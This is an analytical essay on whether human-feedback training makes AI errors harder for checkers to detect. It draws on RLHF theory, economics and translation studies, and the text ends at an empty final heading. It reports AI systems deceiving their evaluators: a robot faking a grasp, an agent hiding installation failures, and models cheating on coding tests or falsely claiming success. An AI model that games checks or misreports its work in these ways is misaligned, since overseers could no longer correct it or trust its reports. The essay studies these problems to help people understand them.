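# Do the errors left in AI models shift toward what human checkers cannot detect?

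## What the question asks, and three possible answers

A large language model is a program that generates text. Companies train these models partly on human judgements. People compare answers and pick the better ones, and training then makes answers of that kind more likely. Errors that people notice lower an answer's rating, so training discourages them, but it does not discourage errors that people miss in the same way. After enough training, the remaining errors may lie mostly in matters that are obscure or laborious to check, where people are unlikely to find them. If so, training may only have left these errors behind while removing others, or it may have added to them.

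Waddington (2026), in *The Presence of Absence*, gives an example of each sort of error from her work as a historian at the University of Leeds. She asked ChatGPT about *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book of 1938. ChatGPT's first answer gave Julius Streicher as the author, but he was the publisher, and Ernst Hiemer wrote the book. Waddington corrected the mistake immediately, and anyone with a library catalogue could have done so in a minute. In a later session, the answer was that Joseph Goebbels had never mentioned the book. This was also wrong, but Waddington knew it only because she had already found the entry in Goebbels' diary. Someone who had not seen the entry would have to search the diary until they found it.

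A paid rater who has a few minutes for each answer will mark down the one that names the wrong author. The rater will very likely accept the wrong claim about the diary, because it is fluent, specific and plausible, and checking it would take an hour in an archive.

Waddington concludes that such failures are "visible only to the people who least need the tool". Her cases fit that conclusion well, but they can't establish how common such failures are, because somebody caught every error she reports. Her sessions also don't show what part training played in producing the errors, so answering that requires looking at how the training works.

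### From ratings to a trained model

The method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as an important tool for deploying the latest machine learning systems. RLHF starts with a model already trained on a large amount of text and then on examples of good answers, and it proceeds in three steps.

1. *Ratings.* The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person says which is better, often on a short scale running from "A is much better" to "B is much better".
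2. *The reward model.* Developers train a second model to predict those choices. Given any prompt and answer, this reward model returns a score that stands in for a human rating.
3. *Optimisation.* The language model generates answers in very large numbers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

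The first step records only which answer the rater preferred. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the others on the screen, and sometimes all of them are wrong. The comparison therefore doesn't record specific errors, such as a false date. If both answers contain the same error, the choice between them gives no information about it. If they differ in an error that the rater can't see, the rater chooses for some other reason, such as clarity or tone.

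Developers usually repeat these steps, so any effect RLHF has on the mix of errors is repeated too. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers of production systems rarely make just one pass, and they keep updating the preference data and the reward models. Lambert describes vendors who deliver ratings in weekly batches, and mentions 14 stages of data collection for Llama 2, a model that Meta released in 2023.

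Human raters no longer provide all the feedback. Other models now supply many of the judgements, and a program can often test answers in mathematics and code directly. Lambert says the balance between human and AI preference data in the newest models is unknown. People are still involved, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its paid workers. In this report, a *checker* is whoever or whatever judges an output during training or evaluation, including a rater, a user, an expert, a test suite or another model. Each kind of checker has blind spots, which may differ from those of the others.

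### Correctness, approval and reward

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse. Correctness, *R\**, is whether the answer is right. Establishing it requires ground truth, a verdict from a method more reliable than the checker under study, such as experts with no time limit. Human approval, *R*^human, is whether a particular person with limited time judges the answer right. The training reward, *R*^train, is the score that training optimises. In ordinary RLHF the reward model supplies this score, because having people score every answer during training would cost too much.

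These three can come apart in two places, and only one of them matters much here.

Training reward and human approval can diverge. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied this using a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters. They trained a second reward model on its labels, then optimised against the second model while tracking the first model's score. Optimising too far against the second model can lower the first model's score. Lambert writes that in such runs the training reward usually keeps climbing while real quality peaks and then declines. In one of his examples, a model repeats rare fragments of text because a quirk in the reward model gives them high scores. This failure is serious, but a person who reads the output sees that something has gone wrong and can reject it.

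The second gap is between human approval and correctness, and it appears when a person reads a wrong answer and approves it. A better reward model would not close this gap, because even a perfect one would reproduce the raters' choices exactly, including their mistaken approvals, and training would then optimise for those choices. The rest of the argument is about this gap.

### Three things training could do to the errors nobody sees

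The *detection rate* is the probability that a given checker notices an error of a given kind, so it depends on both the checker and the kind of error. For the claim about Goebbels, Waddington's detection rate was practically 1, while a hurried rater's might be close to 0. A *missed error* is one that the checker did not notice, whether or not more effort would have revealed it. The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong outputs that a checker approves as correct.

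One answer is *sorting*. Training removes the errors that checkers notice and leaves the rest, so the errors they miss become a larger share of a smaller total. In this case, training hasn't made any errors harder to detect, and most of those that remain were always hard to detect.

The more alarming possibility is *displacement*, in which training raises the number of missed errors, either by creating new ones or by making existing ones harder to notice. For example, a model might start supporting wrong answers with better-looking arguments because raters scored answers with such arguments higher.

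*Spillover* is the opposite effect, in which training on noticed errors also reduces errors that nobody noticed. Suppose raters mark a model down for inventing facts about famous people. If the model learns a general habit of holding back when it has little information, it may also stop inventing facts about obscure people, although no rater ever caught it doing so.

Writers on the subject do not always say which of these they mean. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that optimisation pressure leaves the mistakes of AI systems concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Sorting alone is enough to make that true, almost as a matter of arithmetic. The paper adds that the same pressure could make errors harder to spot over time, which would require displacement. This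 second claim is about what models learn, and only evidence can settle it.

### A worked example

A hypothetical model makes 100 errors on a fixed set of prompts. Eighty are noticeable, and a rater spots each with probability 0.9. The other 20 are obscure, and the rater spots each with probability 0.1. Each round of training removes half the errors the rater spotted and has no other effect.

Each round then removes 45% of the remaining noticeable errors (half of 90%) and 5% of the remaining obscure ones (half of 10%). After *n* rounds, 80 × 0.55^*n* noticeable errors and 20 × 0.95^*n* obscure errors remain. The expected number of missed errors is one tenth of the remaining noticeable errors plus nine tenths of the remaining obscure ones.

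| Rounds | Noticeable errors | Obscure errors | Obscure share | Average detection rate | Expected missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 | 20.0 | 20% | 0.74 | 26.0 |
| 1 | 44.0 | 19.0 | 30% | 0.66 | 21.5 |
| 2 | 24.2 | 18.1 | 43% | 0.56 | 18.7 |
| 3 | 13.3 | 17.1 | 56% | 0.45 | 16.8 |
| 4 | 7.3 | 16.3 | 69% | 0.35 | 15.4 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 15.5 | 79% | 0.27 | 14.3 |

The middle columns make the model look more deceptive. Obscure errors have risen from a fifth of the total to nearly four fifths, and the average detection rate has fallen from 0.74 to about 0.27. If each wrong output contains one error, and the rater approves the output whenever he misses that error, the false positive rate has risen from 0.26 to 0.73.

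But the expected number of missed errors, shown in the last column, has fallen from 26 to about 14. No error became harder to find, and no rater became worse at finding errors. The model has improved by any count of errors, and the percentages look alarming only because the mix of errors changed.

Sorting still does harm, because a clean-looking review stops being decent evidence of clean work. At the start, the rater finds 74 errors in one pass through the outputs and misses 26. After five rounds, the same rater finds about 5 and misses 14. Someone who assumes the rater still catches the same share of errors will underestimate how many were missed, even though that number has fallen.

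Over the five rounds, training removed about 76 noticeable errors. If displacement occurs, some fraction *f* of these come back in obscure form, because the model has learned to be wrong in ways that raters don't catch. For simplicity, this calculation counts them all at the end, with no further removal. Each one adds 0.9 to the expected number of missed errors, so the total is 14.3 + 0.9 × 76 × *f*. It reaches the original 26 when *f* is about 0.17.

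The break-even rate is therefore roughly one in six. If more than about one in six of the removed errors came back as obscure ones, the model would end with more missed errors than it had at the start, despite having far fewer errors overall. Below that rate, some errors would still be replaced by obscure ones, but the total number of missed errors would fall. The break-even rate depends on the starting numbers, which are invented. With 50 errors of each kind at the start, it would be about one in three, because there would be fewer noticeable errors to convert and more obscure ones for training to remove.

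### What a rising share can and cannot tell

To compare the three answers, suppose that under spillover each round removes 20% of the obscure errors instead of 5%, because lessons learned on noticeable errors also remove some obscure ones. Under displacement, suppose that one in four of the removed noticeable errors return as obscure errors. In each case, everything else stays as before.

| Case | Errors left | Obscure share | Average detection rate | Expected missed errors |
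|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 20% | 0.74 | 26.0 |
| Spillover, after five rounds | 10.6 | 62% | 0.40 | 6.3 |
| Sorting, after five rounds | 19.5 | 79% | 0.27 | 14.3 |
| Displacement, after five rounds | 38.5 | 90% | 0.18 | 31.4 |

In all three cases, the obscure share of the remaining errors rises and the average detection rate falls. This holds even when spillover is quite strong, because noticeable errors still disappear faster than obscure ones. Finding that most of a model's remaining errors are obscure therefore tells an evaluator almost nothing about which case occurred. But the last row has five times as many missed errors as there are under spillover.

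Error counts can distinguish the cases that shares can't. The basic measurement uses ground truth to count the errors that checkers miss on the same prompts before and after training. If the count goes up, displacement has outweighed everything else. The prompts have to stay the same because people give better models harder work, which could by itself increase the number of missed errors in daily use.

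A fall in the number of obscure errors is consistent with both sorting and spillover. Telling them apart requires knowing whether those errors fell by more than direct correction can explain. An experiment can test this by withholding all feedback on one kind of error, training on the others, and checking whether the first kind declines anyway.

In the remaining form of displacement, an existing error becomes harder to notice. The useful measure of this is the change in detection rate on matched cases. Wen and colleagues tested human evaluators on a model's answers before and after RLHF, and computed the false positive rate only over questions that both versions got wrong. This removes most of the sorting effect, because easy questions that the trained model now answers correctly are excluded from both sides. A plain before-and-after false positive rate would have mixed the two effects, as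 the worked example shows.

All of these measurements need ground truth for errors that the ordinary checker misses, either from planting errors or from a more thorough second check of a sample. Getting that ground truth takes a lot of work for some errors, and nobody knows how to get it for others.

### Unchecked errors and uncheckable ones

The label "obscure" in the example does not distinguish between two possible reasons for a detection rate of 0.1. Checkers may not have spent enough time looking for the error, or more time may not have helped them find it.

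The claim about Goebbels was *unchecked*. The diary exists and contains the entry, so a sufficiently patient person can check the claim. Another of Waddington's cases was also unchecked. In June 2025 she asked four leading models to explain effective forest management, and all four left out Indigenous practice, which mainstream environmental scholarship documents at length. A reader who knew that scholarship could notice the omission, but other readers would have no reason to look for it, because an omission adds no false statement to the text.

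Even capable people miss errors when their time is limited. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of some 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The ground truth came from three to five people with no time limit, who could settle whatever the evaluators missed.

Expertise doesn't solve the problem either. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in long AI-written research reports from their own fields. Checking one such claim can take hours, and a report may contain hundreds. Among the claims, the researchers hid items with known answers, and they had inserted errors into four in five of these. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden items correctly. They then ruled on disputes in which an AI agent had challenged the existing verdict and supplied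 evidence. Over four rounds, with increasingly capable agents, accuracy on the hidden items rose to 90.9%. So the specialists could correctly judge most of what they had got wrong once somebody or something had gathered the evidence.

Some errors could be detected in principle but may go undetected because checking takes too long. Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* reports that librarians receive requests for documents that chatbots have made up. The Library of Virginia estimates that ChatGPT generated 15% of the reference questions it gets by email. Librarians can rule out an invented book fairly easily with a catalogue. For an invented manuscript, which would exist in only one copy, the library's Sarah Falls says it is "much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist". A full search would settle the question, but the library expects to limit the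 time its staff spend on verification, and any error they haven't found by then will stay undetected.

An *uncheckable* error is one that careful people would approve even with unlimited time. Bowkis and colleagues describe a class of tasks that invites such errors (*hard-to-check tasks* from here on), which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their main example is deciding what a large body of experiments implies about whether an AI system is safe. They also give the historical example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it, and physicists gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. A rater with a physics degree in 1880 would have approved an essay on the aether even after a year of checking. The same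 error is easy to catch today, so whether an error is uncheckable depends on the date as well as the checker.

With more time or better tools, checkers will detect more of the errors that now go unchecked, and sorting will start to remove those too. But sorting never removes errors that no available checker can detect, however many rounds of training follow. Of the three processes, only spillover could reduce these errors, and displacement could add to them without anyone finding out.

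It also limits what any study can establish. Researchers need ground truth to count missed errors, and if they have the ground truth for an error, somebody was able to check it. Experiments can therefore observe sorting, displacement and spillover only among unchecked errors, and any conclusion about uncheckable ones is an extrapolation. Bowkis and colleagues propose a partial way round this, using tasks that a specialist can judge and a layperson can't. The layperson acts as the checker and the specialist supplies the ground truth, so the errors are effectively uncheckable for the layperson. It remains an open question whether models trained under a layperson's supervision go wrong in the same way as models supervised by the best experts, because nobody has ground truth for the errors those experts can't detect.

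## The view that training drives errors out of reviewers' sight

An early case of training that fooled its raters comes from robotics. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots using people's choices between pairs of short clips. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the programs did. One simulated robot learned to backflip from about 900 choices, which a person made in less than an hour.

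Another robot was supposed to grasp an object. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research, it learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp in the clips. The program had begun by moving at random. From time to time a person compared two clips and picked the one that came closer to the goal, and the program shifted towards the behaviour those choices favoured. People who couldn't tell hovering from grasping in a flat picture rewarded both, and hovering is presumably easier. The program could learn to hover there without any notion of a camera or a person watching.

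This is a small-scale example of displacement. A robot moving at random misses the object in ways anyone can see. The trained robot still missed it but appeared to succeed, so training had replaced noticeable errors with ones that reviewers overlooked. Sorting can't do this, because it only removes errors.

The case is weak evidence for this view. OpenAI does not report how often the trick occurred, and the researchers did catch it. They fixed it by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. Human checkers could therefore detect the error once they had a better view.

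### When the measure and the goal come apart

In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano, the 2017 paper's lead author, described a much larger version of the problem. He argues that machine learning is good at reaching any goal that people can measure quickly, because a system can try a huge number of strategies and keep the ones that score well. For example, it can try many ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice and see which ones work. Trial and error doesn't work for helping Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded.

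Christiano gives other pairs of this kind, such as reducing reported crime and preventing crime. A police force that has to bring down complaints can prevent crimes, but it can also discourage people from complaining. He expects that for a while people will notice such tricks and improve the measures, as OpenAI's researchers did when they added white lines. He thinks this work will eventually become too complex for human reasoning, and people will hand it to systems that themselves pursue something easy to measure.

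Christiano writes that machine learning will widen the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure. The gap would widen even if measurable results improved and nothing else changed. The example of a police force that suppresses complaints is more serious because it leaves more crimes unrecorded than before. Only that part of the forecast resembles displacement, and Christiano supports it with reasoning about how whole societies might develop, not with data on the errors of any trained model.

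### From human approval to hidden errors

Bowkis and colleagues apply similar reasoning to research by AI agents into whether the next generation of AI models is safe. They assume that the agents are not *scheming* (covertly pursuing a hidden goal), so their argument doesn't depend on the agents wanting to deceive anyone.

1. On hard-to-check tasks, human approval is not a reliable sign that work is correct.
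2. Training on human feedback pushes agents towards work that *appears* correct to human judges.
3. Whatever errors remain will therefore resemble the errors that people don't spot.
4. Continued pressure of this kind could make errors harder and harder to spot.
5. Researchers could then review the work, find nothing wrong, and release a dangerous model in the belief that it is safe.

In most fields the last step would be less worrying, because later experiments often expose earlier mistakes. In safety research, a mistake might be discovered only after the model had done serious harm.

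Step 3 requires only sorting, as in the worked example, but step 4 requires displacement. Surviving another round of training doesn't make an old error harder to find, so the model would have to start making new kinds of errors or presenting the old ones more convincingly. If "harder to spot" describes only the average remaining error, step 4 adds nothing to step 3.

Bowkis and colleagues argue for both steps but don't measure either, though they cite some behaviour that fits step 2. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures are decent evidence that models produce work that looks better than it is, but they count failures that evaluators caught, so they don't measure how much of that work gets past reviewers.

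The paper acknowledges that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but predicts that this will change as agents take on work that is harder to verify. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay that shares the underlying worry, also places most of the difficulty in the future. When a person can read and judge a record of what a model did, developers can get ground truth and fix the fault. The trouble starts when a system's actions are too complex for its overseers to follow, which the essay's author thought had not really happened yet.

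Step 4 follows from step 3 only if training favours missed errors, rather than merely leaving them alone. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) describes one way this can happen. An automatic checker reviews a "student" model's answers, and a "teacher" model corrects the ones the checker rejects. If developers train the student only on the corrections, training doesn't directly encourage or discourage the missed errors. If they also train it on the answers the checker accepted, the student learns to repeat errors the checker can't catch, because some of those answers are wrong.

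RLHF also reinforces what its raters accept, so when a rater approves a wrong answer, similar answers become more likely. But an approved correct answer is rewarded just as much, so wrong answers gain an advantage only if the model produces them more readily than correct ones or if raters prefer them. The robot, for example, presumably hovered more readily than it grasped, and a rater who can't check a date might well prefer a confident wrong one to an admission of doubt. How much displacement to expect depends largely on how often one of these conditions holds, which we can't infer just from the fact that RLHF reinforces what raters approve.

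Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons to expect trouble, most of which do not depend on pressure from raters. AI agents may make mistakes that no human would make, in places where no reviewer would think to look. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of a safety test to the model taking it. Agents can also produce research faster than people can carefully review it, and their arguments may come to rely on concepts that people cannot follow.

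Errors in AI research may also be correlated, because agents share training data and sometimes the same model. Suppose ten papers each support the conclusion that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. All ten would mislead about once in ten million cases if those chances were independent, but in one case out of five if the 20% were the chance that a single assumption they all rest on is false. A reviewer who checked each paper separately might never notice the difference.

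These reasons make the evidence harder to interpret. If a study found that reviewers catch a smaller share of errors in AI research than in human research, strange mistakes, overworked reviewers or the AI's greater skill could explain the gap, even if training had not pushed errors out of reviewers' sight. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* reports that a strong student's errors are subtle by nature, so even a checker that shares none of its blind spots catches fewer of them.

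Bowkis and colleagues suggest a future exercise in which one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a body of research and another team tries to find them. This would show which errors get past reviewers, but not whether ordinary training produces such errors, because the agent would have been told to hide them.

### When measured work crowds out the rest

Economists studied a version of this problem long before language models existed. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to neglect what the tests don't measure, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Which side is right depends on how work on what is tested and work on what isn't affect each other, and a simple version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model makes this precise.

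A teacher puts effort *t*₁ into basic skills, which the tests measure, and effort *t*₂ into higher-order thinking, which they don't. The school pays her α for each unit of *t*₁. It pays nothing for *t*₂, but she gets a private benefit β from each unit because she cares about that part of the job. Her effort costs her

(*t*₁² + *t*₂²)/2 + γ·*t*₁·*t*₂

where γ lies between −1 and 1. If γ is positive, effort on one task makes further effort on the other more costly, perhaps because both take up the same hours. If γ is negative, effort on one task makes the other cheaper. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026), a paper about combining the outputs of several AI models, uses the economists' names for these cases, *substitutability* and *complementarity*.

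The teacher increases each kind of effort until another unit would cost her as much as it brings in. This gives two equations:

α = *t*₁ + γ·*t*₂ and β = *t*₂ + γ·*t*₁

Solving them for the unmeasured effort gives

*t*₂ = (β − γα)/(1 − γ²)

which holds as long as both efforts are positive. Raising α by one unit changes *t*₂ by −γ/(1 − γ²). Stronger pay for test scores therefore reduces the unmeasured effort only when γ is positive, which is to say only when the two tasks compete. The table shows the unmeasured effort for β = 1.

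| Pay for measured effort (α) | Tasks compete (γ = 0.5) | Tasks are independent (γ = 0) | Tasks help each other (γ = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 2.33 |
| 2.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.67 |

Let *t*₁ be a language model's care over things that raters check, and *t*₂ its care over things they don't. If the two compete, stronger pressure from ratings reduces care over unchecked things and raters miss more errors, which is displacement. If they are independent, care over unchecked things stays the same, as it does under sorting. If they help each other, care over unchecked things rises too, which is spillover. People who expect displacement by neglect are in effect assuming that the two compete, meaning that γ is positive.

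Holmstrom and Milgrom also see a stronger case for rewarding the measurable task when the tasks help each other. When the tasks compete, they advise employers to reward it less, and sometimes to pay a fixed wage. They use this to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom reward builders for finishing on time, although delays are common and unpleasant. A builder with a bonus for speed would have less reason to be courteous or attend to detail, which the homeowner values but can't easily measure.

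Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this reasoning to AI. Their agent divides a limited budget of effort among many aspects of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them. They prove that the agent will generally put less effort into the uncovered aspects than it would if it divided the same budget ideally. They conclude that reward hacking (getting high scores without doing what the scores are for) results from the structure of the situation, and that developers can't simply patch it.

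The proof assumes much of what is in dispute. It fixes the agent's budget, so effort on one aspect of quality has to come from another, and its main result assumes that effort on one aspect never improves any other. It also compares the trained agent with an ideal division of effort rather than with the agent before training. An agent that falls short of that ideal may still take more care over unchecked matters than it did before training, for instance because training made its effort more productive, and the number of missed errors would then have fallen.

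Wang and Huang also make an argument about agents that use tools, which doesn't depend on competition for effort. Each tool adds at least one way for work to go wrong, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, an agent with 10 tools has at least 55 aspects of quality to check, and one with 20 tools has at least 210. Unless developers expand their checking at a similar rate, the share of these aspects they check shrinks towards zero as tools are added. Missed errors could then increase because the work had changed, even if training had no effect on them.

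It is hard to say whether γ is positive for a language model. A teacher's hours are limited, so it's natural to assume that her tasks compete. A model's answers are limited in length, so words that go into pleasing a rater leave less room for caveats. But much of what makes an answer good does not compete for space. If a model gets better at recognising when it lacks information, it can apply that skill just as easily whether or not a rater will check the answer. The sign of γ may well differ from one kind of error to another.

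The private benefit β is a bigger problem for the analogy. In the economic model, the teacher cares about curiosity to some fixed extent, and the school can't change this by paying for test scores. Training, however, directly changes a language model's dispositions, so RLHF might strengthen or weaken any tendency the model had to take care over things that aren't checked. Missed errors could therefore increase or decrease even if γ were zero.

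For the same reason, poor work on unmeasured tasks doesn't prove that measured tasks drew effort away from them. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that AI models "seem to barely try at all" on very hard-to-check tasks. Even if this one observer's impression is accurate, a low β would produce the same behaviour without tasks competing for effort. The essay suggests that the causes are partly separate from those that lead models to try to appear successful.

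The formula also describes only neglect, but the robot hand produced a convincing imitation of the result that people were looking for. Teachers can do this too. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention one in South Carolina who gave her geography students answers to statewide tests to improve her own performance rating. Explaining such imitation requires a model of what the checker can see.

### When raters see only part of what happened

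Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) provide such a model for RLHF in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Their rater knows what she values but sees only part of what the AI did. For example, she might see the log of a software installation but not the state of the computer. She rates the work based on what she believes probably happened.

Each piece of work then has a true value, *G*, and an apparent value, *G*_obs, which is the value the rater expects given what she saw. Ordinary RLHF treats her ratings as if she had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, the behaviour it favours is whatever has the highest average *apparent* value. Lang and colleagues define two errors that the rater can make about a piece of work:

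- overestimation error: the larger of 0 and *G*_obs − *G*
- underestimation error: the larger of 0 and *G* − *G*_obs

They then compare the AI's behaviour with a reference, which in their main result is the best possible behaviour. *Deceptive inflation* means that average overestimation is higher than under the reference and the work also looks better on average. *Overjustification* means that average underestimation is lower than under the reference but the work is actually worse, because the AI has given up too much quality to make its good work more visible.

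One of their examples of deceptive inflation is an agent that has to install the CUDA software. The agent can suppress error messages, so that a failed installation leaves the same log as no attempt. In an invented example of how the incentive arises, a successful installation is worth 10, an openly reported failure −2, a hidden failure −4 and no attempt 0, and half of all attempts fail. An attempt is then worth 4 on average if the agent reports errors openly and 3 if it suppresses them.

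Suppose a rater who sees no message about CUDA in a log thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the agent never tried. She values that log at −0.4. Suppressing errors then has an average apparent value of 4.8, compared with 4 for open reporting, so RLHF teaches the agent to suppress errors. On average, she overestimates the value of its work by 1.8. With these numbers, she would have to put the chance of a hidden failure above 50% to remove the incentive.

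To illustrate overjustification, Lang and colleagues imagine a doctoral student who meets her adviser for an hour a week. She could describe last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the meeting on what to do next. If she spends the whole hour on last week's work, her adviser is better informed but the project suffers. In their software example, an agent fills the log with details that the rater would rather not read, because if it completed a task without logging it, she might think it had skipped the task.

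Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF settles on behaviour that isn't truly the best, at least one of these two failures must occur. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations and that the best behaviour doesn't also look best. For any behaviour, average apparent value minus average true value equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. The behaviour that RLHF favours looks better than the best behaviour but is worse, so this difference must be larger for it. Its overestimation must therefore be higher, its underestimation lower, or both.

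If each answer is either right or wrong and the rater either approves or rejects it, average overestimation is the fraction of all answers that are wrong but approved. Deceptive inflation then means that the model produces more of these missed errors than the best possible model would. The theorem doesn't guarantee that RLHF will produce any deception, because overjustification alone doesn't hide anything.

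The result describes the end point of ideal training. It assumes one rater with fixed values, whose choices follow her beliefs apart from random noise, and an algorithm that finds the behaviour with the highest apparent value. Lang and colleagues consider their model of the rater optimistic and expect practical problems to be at least as bad. But actual training stops well short of this ideal, and usually penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. A model that almost never produces a successful imitation by chance may not be rewarded enough to learn how.

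Lang and colleagues' model suits AI agents better than chatbots. An agent often works out of view, and a person may see only a log or the final result. Someone rating a single written answer can see all of it but lacks the time or knowledge to check it. The model can represent this because it allows the rater to hold any belief about what she sees, but it doesn't explain why a fluent wrong answer would mislead her. The model also leaves out cases in which the rater reads the AI's own account of its work, which language models produce whenever they summarize what they have done.

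If developers knew exactly what the rater would believe on seeing each log, they could use that knowledge to help correct the training. In four small simulated cases where ordinary RLHF failed to find the best behaviour, a corrected version found it in three, one of them by luck. It failed in the CUDA example, where a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Developers therefore cannot learn from such ratings, however many they collect, which of the two the rater would prefer.

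Like Wang and Huang's result, the theorem compares a trained model with an ideal one. A model could show deceptive inflation in this sense and still make fewer errors that reviewers miss than it did before training, if it started out bad enough. Testing for displacement requires comparing the trained model with the same model before RLHF, as Wen and colleagues did.

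## The views that hidden errors are merely left behind, or are fixed along with the rest

Errors can end up concentrated where checkers don't find them even if nothing pushes them there. In *Software Testing Techniques*, Beizer (1990) called this the *pesticide paradox*, in which every method of preventing or finding bugs leaves some "subtler bugs against which those methods are ineffectual". Unlike insects that survive a pesticide, software bugs that survive a test don't breed, so the total number of bugs still falls.

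Beizer adds that the same tests find fewer bugs over time, because programmers who hear about their bugs change their habits and make fewer of those kinds. Good feedback and responsive programmers speed this up. The software improves during this process, as the model did in the worked example of sorting.

Beizer also describes firms that tested a release extensively and thought it the best-tested product they had ever shipped, only for it to fail worse than any before it. Such firms don't know how much less effective their tests have become. Their programs have probably also become more complicated, because in Beizer's view people keep making software as complex as they can manage. The number of missed bugs can then rise even though no programmer has learned to hide them. The same could happen as people give language models longer and harder tasks.

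Beizer's laws are generalisations from experience. Research on machine translation provides quantitative evidence, because professional translators can judge translations more reliably than the usual raters.

### Translation errors that only some readers notice

In 2018 Hassan and colleagues reported that their Chinese–English system translated news as well as professional translators did. Bilingual crowd workers had scored single sentences and found no significant difference. For *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) had professional translators, instead of crowd workers, choose between human and machine translations from the same study, with ties allowed. The translators judged both isolated sentences and whole articles of about eight sentences. Some compared each version with the Chinese original for meaning, while others saw only the English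 and judged how well it read.

When comparing isolated sentences, the translators who could see the Chinese preferred the human version in 86 of 189 comparisons, excluding ties, which is no better than chance. For whole articles, they preferred it in 104 of 178. With ties included, the machine version won 50% of the sentence comparisons but only 37% of the article comparisons. The translators who saw only the English preferred the human version for both, but more strongly for whole articles (99 of 143) than for sentences (106 of 172).

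In one article about an app, the human translator always called the app "WeChat Move the Car". The machine translation called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different places. A rater who sees one sentence at a time can't notice that the name changes.

This experiment was small, the translators agreed with one another only weakly, and it recorded preferences rather than errors. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) counted errors directly and on a much larger scale. They collected machine translations from a 2020 competition, added human translations of the same texts, and asked professional translators to mark the errors in each passage with the whole document in view. A major error, meaning a real mistake of translation or grammar, carried a penalty of five points, and most smaller flaws carried a penalty of one. Other professionals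 and a group of crowd workers, who also saw the document, gave each passage a single score from 0 to 6. The table shows average results for four of the ten Chinese–English translations.

| Translation | Error points from professionals (lower is better) | Professionals' score, 0–6 | Crowd workers' score, 0–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 3.43 | 4.34 | 5.09 |
| Human B | 3.62 | 4.29 | 5.03 |
| VolcTrans (machine with fewest error points) | 5.03 | 4.03 | 5.04 |
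| THUNLP (machine) | 5.34 | 3.98 | 5.11 |

Both groups of professionals ranked the human translations first. The crowd workers saw hardly any difference and ranked a machine first. In the competition's own crowd ratings, Human B came last of nine. The crowd workers who used the 0–6 scale could see the whole document, so lack of context can't explain their scores. They presumably lacked the skill or the patience. The translators in the 2018 experiment had the skill but lacked context when they judged single sentences.

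None of these systems learned from raters' approval. Developers train such systems mainly to reproduce existing human translations, so training didn't reward errors that raters missed, and displacement can't explain the result. Researchers may have used past ratings to decide which designs to pursue, but choosing among a few designs a year is a far weaker pressure than RLHF.

Strictly speaking, sorting doesn't explain it either, since raters' corrections weren't what removed the noticeable errors. Imitating a great deal of human text probably makes sentences fluent well before it makes translations accurate. English–German machine translations had 2.1 times as many error points as human ones for fluency, but 3.3 times as many for accuracy, which a reader can't judge without the original. And a system that translates one sentence at a time, like the one Läubli and colleagues tested, can't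 keep an app's name consistent. The translation studies therefore support a broader claim than sorting, that whatever improves a system tends to remove the conspicuous errors first, and ordinary checkers then catch a smaller share of the rest.

Läubli and colleagues cite a study of 2012 translation systems, which concluded that crowd workers could evaluate them without experts, given proper quality control. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) cautions that findings from older systems may not hold for better ones. If so, crowd workers became inadequate because they stayed much the same while the translations improved, as with Beizer's worn-out test suite.

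### Faster progress where checking is easy

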